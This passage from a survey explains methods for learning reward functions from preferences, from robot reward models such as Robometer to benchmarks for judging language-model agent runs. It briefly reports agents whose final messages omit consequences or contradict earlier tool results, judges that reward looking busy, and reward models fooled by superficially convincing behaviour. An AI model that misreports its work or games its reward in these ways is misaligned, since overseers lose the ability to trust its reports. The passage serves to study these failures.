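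Tung and colleagues also measured how well the learned weights matched the true ones over a range of feature values, rather than how well agents trained on them performed in new environments. This measure is reasonable when the reward is a weighted sum, because correct weights remain correct when the layout changes. But like any method with hand-chosen features, CRED can't learn a weight for a feature that isn't on its list.

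### Choosing questions for the target setting

A designer who knows where the reward will be used can ask about the distinctions that matter there. Suppose the wheeled robot will move to an empty hall. Its three candidate rewards treat bumps differently, but the hall contains nothing to bump into, so all three rank every possible run in the same order. A question about bumps could provide 0.88 bits of information about the reward, but the answer wouldn't help the robot choose how to act in the hall.

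Ellis and colleagues avoid such questions by scoring each query as follows:

score = sum over possible answers of (chance of the answer × average similarity of the reward functions that remain plausible after it)

The software measures similarity on trajectories from the target setting, but the person watches clips from the original setting. All the candidates are already equivalent in the empty hall, so no question can improve the score.

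The researchers tested this on a simulated feeding task. The questions showed a Sawyer robot arm, but the reward was for a different arm, a Jaco. The true reward was the negative distance between the gripper and an unknown point where the spoon should go. With a synthetic teacher that gave the better answer about 95% of the time, all three versions of the method learned a reward for the Jaco more efficiently than information gain did. The method also beat information gain in a second test, where the questions concerned comments on a forum about pets' health and the target was a philosophy forum.

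The feeding reward was easy to transfer because it depended only on the gripper's position, which means the same thing for both arms. A reward based on joint angles would have been much harder to transfer, since the same angles can put the two grippers in different places. The experiment compared reward functions, not the behaviour of a Jaco arm trained on the learned reward. To use the method, a designer needs example trajectories from the target setting and a reward model with few enough parameters for Bayesian updating. Ellis and colleagues leave large neural networks to future work.

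### Attaching a reason to the preference

Sometimes a designer can't separate two features, for instance when the clips come from old recordings. The person answering can then say which feature mattered. An earlier study of an off-road robot found that such reasons added little once regularisation had smoothed the reward, but it didn't test what happens when an accidental feature changes.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tests this. Its method, ReCouPLe, represents each clip and each reason as a vector (a list of numbers). It splits the clip's vector into one part along the reason's vector and another at right angles to it. Each part contributes to the clip's reward. If the part along "the cube is larger" contributes 3 and the other part contributes 2, the clip's reward is 5.

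In the stricter version of the method, training also penalises any difference between the two clips in the second part of the reward, so the reward model must predict the person's choice from the first part alone. For example, if one clip gets 3 for the first part and 2 for the second, and the other gets 1 and 2, the choice depends entirely on the first part, 3 against 1. A further penalty stops the first part from accounting for the whole reward.

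In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes in one task and place the larger of two cubes in another. In the training clips, the larger cube was always red in the first task and always blue in the second. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model still scored the correct clip higher, with results for the stricter version of ReCouPLe.

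| Reward model | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, choices only | 54% | 83% |
| Both tasks, choices only | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, choices and reasons | 82% | 94% |

The problem was worse when the reward model learned from images. With choices only, it was right about picking 17% of the time after the swap, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was evidently following the colour. With reasons, it was right 71% of the time after learning from two tasks and 96% after learning from four.

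The opposite colours probably matter as much as the reasons. If the larger cube were red in every clip, the vector for "the cube is larger" could end up representing red instead. This can't happen if the model has to use the same reason for a red cube in one task and a blue cube in another. Reasons may therefore help most when they connect tasks with different accidental features.

ReCouPLe also helped with a new task. After learning from 6,000 comparisons on three tasks, it correctly predicted 66% of preferences on a fourth, compared with 55% without reasons, though 66% is still not far above guessing. The method doesn't need a reason for every answer. With reasons for only a quarter of the answers, its accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 78%.

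A program supplied all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. In the cube tasks, the reason it gave was always the true cause of its preference. People may give a reason that sounds sensible but didn't determine their choice, and ReCouPLe would then direct the reward towards the wrong feature. The paper acknowledges that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

### Adapting to a new task

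A reward for opening windows can't fully describe how to open a door, but it may be a good starting point. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, look for initial network parameters that are easy to adapt:

best starting point = the ψ that minimises the sum over old tasks of lossᵢ(ψ − α × gradient of lossᵢ at ψ)

Here ψ stands for the network's parameters and α for the size of a training step. The goal is to find parameters that fit each old task well after a small adjustment, rather than parameters that already fit every old task. When answers about a new task arrive, the software returns to these parameters and adapts them again using all the new answers.

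One study pretrained a reward model on ten robot-arm tasks and tested it on six others, using a synthetic teacher throughout. With a twentieth of the answers that PEBBLE had used, the method reached nearly 100% success on almost all the new tasks, while PEBBLE usually failed with so few. But this saving counts only answers about the new task. The pretraining data covered 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. Pretraining on this scale makes sense when the old tasks already have reward functions that can produce the answers automatically. If people had to answer those questions, pretraining would take more effort than it saved.

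Hejna and Sadigh also ran small tests with people. Using the pretrained reward, one expert user taught a robot arm to close a window, which PEBBLE couldn't learn from the same person's answers. On closing a door, PEBBLE made progress by slamming the arm into it, while the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. The researchers cite this as an example of how pretraining can restrict the new reward too much. On a simpler reaching task, the pretrained model did better for all four users, each of whom gave 48 answers per method. Its performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

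The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm, with reward models pretrained on synthetic answers. In two reaching tests, the arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres from the goal, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. Both methods' averages were outside the 2.5 centimetres that counted as success. The researchers trained the policies in a simulator and then moved them to the robot, so the tests measure how well the policies transferred and give only indirect evidence about the rewards.

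It is unclear how similar the tasks must be. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better when the new task is very different from the old ones. Training one reward model on a much wider range of tasks can make such cases rarer.

### Adapting to a new person

A different person may want the same job done in another way. The best evidence on this comes from Marta and colleagues, who added a new style to an existing skill. Their low-rank method, mentioned earlier, keeps the original reward network frozen. For a layer with a table of weights W, it uses

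new weights = W + B × A

and trains only the narrow tables B and A. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. With the width of 16 used in the experiments, B and A have 8,192 between them. B starts at zero, so the new reward is identical to the old one until the first answer changes it.

Protecting the old skill can slow learning of the new style. On the simulated drawer task with 200 answers, the low-rank method scored 3,576 on the original task and −94 on the new style, while ordinary refitting scored 2,971 and −18. With 400 answers, the low-rank method did better on both.

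The researchers then tested the method on a four-legged robot that could already follow a person and now had to stay on one side of them. The table gives results from 20 runs per method. SURF is the earlier method that adds artificial answers.

| Method | Successful runs | Near-collisions | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 65% | 10% | 0.59 m |
| SURF | 75% | 40% | 1.13 m |
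| Ordinary refitting | 10% | 20% | 0.61 m |

The low-rank method and SURF differed by only two successful runs, but SURF's robot came close to hitting the person much more often. In a second test, a real arm had to close a drawer slowly. The arm pushed the drawer 2.6 centimetres with the low-rank method, 1.4 with SURF and almost not at all with ordinary refitting. It didn't close the drawer with any of them, which the researchers blame on differences between the simulated drawer and the real one.

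A synthetic teacher answered the questions even in the experiments with real robots, although Marta and colleagues saw no difference when they gave the answers themselves. The new style was also compatible with the old task, since a robot can follow someone while staying on one side. If a new owner disagreed with the previous one about the task itself, such as whether the robot should follow people at all, they would need to change the part of the reward that this method is designed to preserve.

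## Reward models meant for many tasks

The reward models described so far learned one task or a few related ones, so each new task needed new answers or at least some adaptation. A newer approach is to train one large model that can score a robot arm's attempts at almost any task. The user types an instruction such as "put the bowl on the table", the robot records a video of its attempt, and the model returns a reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted 114 methods that use large pretrained models to score robot behaviour.

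### A million trajectories

Robometer, released in March 2026, is a good example because its developers published detailed tests of each part. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined existing data sets into a collection of just over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, plus videos of people. About four-fifths came from collections of expert demonstrations, and another 13% from collections that mix successes and failures, most of them simulated.

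Robometer is built on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, with 4 billion parameters. It reads the instruction and eight frames from each of one or two videos, and has three outputs:

- *Progress*, a number from 0 to 1 for each frame of the first video. In a demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T.
- *Success*, the probability at each frame that the robot has finished the task.
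- *Preference*, the probability that the first video shows the task done better than the second.

Training minimises the sum of three cross-entropy losses, one for each output. When an agent is learning, there is usually only one video to score, so the progress output supplies the reward. Training on comparisons still influences the progress output, because all three outputs share one network.

For its preference output, Robometer takes both videos as input together and predicts which one is preferred, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would score each video separately and compare the scores. In a test on new robots, this change raised the model's rank agreement (explained below) from 0.33 to 0.64.

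### Comparisons that nobody made

No annotator compared any videos for Robometer. Software constructed the pairs and decided the winners by three rules:

- *Success beats failure.* Given two attempts at the same instruction, the expert demonstration wins. If both attempts have progress scores, the higher score wins.
- *The right task beats the wrong one.* Software picks videos of two different tasks and shows the model one of the two instructions. The video that matches it wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
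- *Forwards beats backwards.* Software takes part of a demonstration, say frames 2 to 8, and makes a second version that plays to frame 8 and then runs back to frame 5. The original wins, and the progress target falls during the reversed part.

Human judgement still played an indirect part. People had recorded most of the demonstrations, and human evaluators had already scored the runs in one of the data sets. The researchers also spent about two minutes per source watching ten trajectories to find out how long before the end of a recording the robot usually finished the task.

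Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *RoboReward*, Robometer's main rival. They trained models on 45,000 robot episodes to score a whole episode from 1 to 5. Their source data contained mostly successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot hadn't carried out, or by cutting the video off early. People checked the examples in the test set. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes several other general-purpose robot reward models that learn from constructed failures or mismatched instructions.

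### Ranking unfamiliar runs

To test Robometer, its developers recorded new trajectories at three universities, some of them with robots that were not in the training data. The paper's text puts the number at 976, but its table of test data adds up to 571. For each task, the researchers compared the model's final rewards with the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. This is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with a simpler treatment of ties.

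Robometer scored 0.64 in the paper's tables (0.66 in its text), while the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 and the larger one 0.47. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, it scored 0.55, so most of its lead over the smaller RoboReward model came from its larger data set.

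They also trained versions without some of the ingredients:

| Training | Correlation of progress with time, on successful runs | Rank agreement | Gap in final reward between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Adding comparisons helped a lot, even when every video came from a successful demonstration. The rule about rewound video mattered most of the three, because rank agreement fell to 0.48 without it.

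The correlation in the first column of numbers barely changes, although many papers use it to judge reward models. It is high for any output that rises steadily through a successful video. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a clock would score a perfect 1 without using the video.

They also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, where all the failures happened naturally. Robometer's rank agreement was 0.47 and the smaller RoboReward model's was 0.31. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI given only a fixed prompt and the video frames, scored 0.70. Specialised training on robot data is therefore no longer clearly the best way to rank finished attempts, although a 4-billion-parameter model is much easier to run on a robot.

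Detecting setbacks during a run was much harder. When a robot lost progress from one second to the next, Robometer's output fell only 26% of the time and RoboReward's 4%. GPT-6.1 Sol's output fell 24% of the time when it received the whole sequence and 36% when it compared two frames at a time. A model that can pick the best of several finished attempts may therefore still not give an agent reliable step-by-step rewards.

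### Training a real robot

In the most practical test of Robometer, a robot arm had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. A pretrained policy succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% after training with RoboReward's. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

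RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had moved the wrong object. The reward model also determined when an attempt counted as a success, so these mistakes ended episodes early and reinforced the wrong behaviour. But RoboReward was designed to score complete episodes, and here it had to score them while they were still in progress. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference on the bowl task, 17 successes against 11, could partly be luck.

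In their own experiments on real robots, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that policies trained with RoboReward did better than those trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, but that policies trained with rewards given by people did best. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out runs correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the resulting policy. By contrast, accurate reward models produced terrible agents in the feeding and reaching experiments described earlier. One possible reason for the difference is that the policies in this study had already learned from demonstrations, so they were less likely to try behaviour absent from the reward model's training data.

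### When a rule or a model answers for a person

Constructing comparisons by rule can produce large datasets without tiring human labellers. Robometer's training used about 416,000 pairs. The comparisons can also include failed runs, which are hard to label in any other way. It is hard to say how much progress a robot has made at each moment of a failed attempt, but easy to say that the attempt was worse than a success.

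The saving in human time may be smaller than it seems, though. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took four seconds per answer, and at that pace people could judge 416,000 pairs in about 460 hours. Longer videos would take several times that, but a company could still afford it.

The three rules leave out most of what people's answers were meant to supply. They can teach a model whether the robot did the task, but not whether it did it gently, safely or in the way its owner likes. If two demonstrations both succeed but one slams the drawer, none of the rules ranks the quieter one higher. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer doesn't learn to recognise dangerous states and can't detect contact forces. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite research by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe or superficially convincing behaviour that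 human evaluators rejected.

Rules also make the same mistake every time. The target t/T counts a demonstrator's pause as progress. A rewound video teaches the model that progress can fall, but a cup slipping out of a gripper doesn't look like a reversed video of someone picking it up. Wrong instructions teach the model to tell tasks apart, but they don't cover a robot that picks up the right object and puts it in the wrong place. In the test on 1,117 videos, most evaluators found errors like this the hardest to detect step by step.

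A general-purpose model can also choose the better video. This is more flexible than a rule, because the model can handle instructions nobody planned for, but its errors become training data. One of Robometer's sources came with success labels from a vision-language model. The labels were so unreliable that the researchers used a second model to filter them, which removed 45% of the trajectories. They also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method in which a vision-language model compares the final frames of two videos. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it picked the better attempt only 55.5% of the time, against 82.5% for Robometer. GPT-6.1 Sol's results suggest that newer models would do much better, especially if they see the whole video.

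None of the 27 evaluators had an equivalent of the "can't tell" button for when the camera missed the decisive moment. Many of these models still reported progress when no camera view showed the task.

### Agents that work in text

Language models now also work as agents that search the web, call other software and edit code. The language model is the policy, and a trajectory contains the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Comparing two of these trajectories is much harder than comparing two chatbot replies.

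Agent runs are harder to judge than robot clips, partly because they are longer. A robot clip lasts a second or two, but a pair of agent runs can exceed 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it software output. The agent's last message is also a poor guide to the rest of the run. It may leave out consequences, such as a deleted file. It may also give a flight price that contradicts the search result the agent received 20 steps earlier, which a reader can only discover by checking the log. Users also change their minds partway through, so an action that was correct at the start may be wrong by the end. People who judge only what is easy to see can be misled, as the viewers of the kitchen robot were.

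#### Judging the whole run or each step

Judging the whole run is simplest, and it weighs good and bad steps by their result. But one judgement gives little information about which steps helped. If a coding agent takes 200 steps to fix a bug and the tests pass, a single reward for success credits the useful edit and the 50 steps spent in the wrong file equally. The learning algorithm needs many runs to tell them apart.

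Step-level judgements give faster feedback, but the judge has to know which steps are useful before the outcome is clear. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) scores the runs of coding agents by hand-written rules. One set of rules rewards agents for running tests between edits, while another penalises tests and rewards going straight from editing to submission. The same run can therefore score well or badly depending on which working style the designer prefers. The paper uses these rules only to score existing runs, not to train an agent.

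Software can also use final results to estimate the value of individual steps. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes two reward models for coding agents. SWE-RM predicts whether a completed run will solve the problem. The OpenHands critic learns from an automatic check at the end of each run. Its training passes the result back to earlier steps, so the critic can estimate partway through a run how well it is likely to end. Neither description mentions people comparing runs.

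### Testing the judges

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two agent runs. It contains 1,171 pairs of runs in seven sets, which cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing harmful requests and handling tasks that the available tools can't help with. About 70% of the runs are ordinary, and the rest contain deliberate flaws, such as an ignored budget or a failed tool call repeated without changes.

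Three language models scored each run, and software formed pairs from runs with different scores. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.86, depending on the type of task. Kappa is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These are high figures for such complicated material. However, they measure how well the two people agreed with each other, which doesn't establish that the language models' labels were right. The researchers also discarded pairs on which the models couldn't settle, so the benchmark leaves out many cases where people might reasonably disagree.

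The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 69.96% of the time on average across the seven sets, where guessing would give 50%. The best conventional reward model, which scores each run separately, averaged 69.21%. Different judges did best on different tasks. GPT-5 judged 85% of refusals correctly but only 46% of the hardest multi-turn plans. Accuracy dropped sharply on inputs above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing. Stronger models have come out since, so current judges may well do better.

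The errors followed recognisable patterns:

- Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly.
- They gave credit for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request.
- They treated repeating a failed call as a sensible attempt to recover.
- They overlooked a harmful final step when it followed many harmless ones.

An agent trained on such judgements could learn to look busy, although anyone with the patience to read the log could find this out.

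*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites, collected from four language models on five existing benchmarks. An expert reviewed each trajectory and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself unnecessarily. Automatic judges can therefore be checked against people on complete runs. The reviews also showed that hand-written checks tended to report fewer successes than the experts did. For example, a rule that requires one particular final page may reject an agent that reached the goal another way.

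### Training on people's judgements

The most detailed recent attempt to train agents on human judgements concerns privacy. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, June 2026) studies agents that read someone's emails, calendar and other records before writing a message on their behalf. Such an agent might mention a colleague's illness when explaining why a meeting has moved. Whether that is acceptable depends on who will read the message, so it is hard to write a fixed rule for it.

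Language models generated the situations and the responses. A group of 599 people then made 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs of responses. They chose the better response, marked whether each one leaked private information or omitted something useful, and explained why. Pairs of annotators agreed on the better response 78% of the time, for a kappa of 0.61.

Agreement about omissions was 76%, but the kappa was 0.12. Annotators marked 16.5% of responses as omitting something, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time. Annotators also saw only a short description of the situation and the two final messages, not the records the agent had read, so they usually noticed an omission only when the other message contained the missing fact. The data are therefore judgements of what an agent finally did, not of its whole trajectory.

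The researchers tried two ways of turning these annotations into rewards. First, they trained three reward models on them. On 200 unseen pairs, these models predicted people's choice 77% to 83% of the time, up from 43% to 52% before training. Second, they used a language model without further training and showed it people's annotations and explanations for the same situation whenever it compared two new responses.

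The table shows the results for one small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, as percentages of responses. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with an automatic check, taken from earlier work, that searches a message for listed words and phrases.

| Reward used in training | Leaked something | Omitted something | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56 | 53 | 19 |
| Automatic text check | 38 | 62 | 22 |
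| Reward model trained on annotations | 28 | 62 | 26 |
| Judge that reads the annotations | 29 | 51 | 33 |

The trained reward model was the most accurate of the three, at 83%, yet it led the agent to withhold useful information more often. The researchers had left the omission labels out of its training because there were so few. The judge that read the annotations did best on all three small models, while the trained reward model did worse than the automatic check on one of them.

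Showing the judge people's explanations requires annotations for every situation used in training, whereas a trained reward model can score situations nobody has annotated. The evaluation may favour the winning method, because the models that measured leaks and omissions were also given human annotations of the test situations.

### How much still depends on people

For code and tool use, the sources mostly describe automatic checks, though they don't give what share of agent training relies on human judgement. *Agent trajectories as programs* says that reward systems for coding models have typically focused on whether the final result is right or wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) contrasts RLHF with training on verifiable rewards, which replaces people's comparisons with checks such as whether the code passes its tests.

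*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on programming problems, software repairs, and tool use in more than 150 simulated services. For tool use, software checks that each call is valid and that the database ends up in the right state. A judge then assesses whether the final state satisfies the user's request. The rewards described for this stage don't use people's comparisons of runs.

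Automatic checks suit these tasks because a test suite can run thousands of times, and neither fatigue nor a confident summary affects its results. They are less useful when the result has to please someone. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which discusses rewards for coding agents, gives the example of a web page, where people quickly notice clumsy animation or a confusing layout but struggle to write rules that would catch them. It also reports that developers mostly extract user feedback from old logs for later rounds of training, instead of using it while the agent learns.
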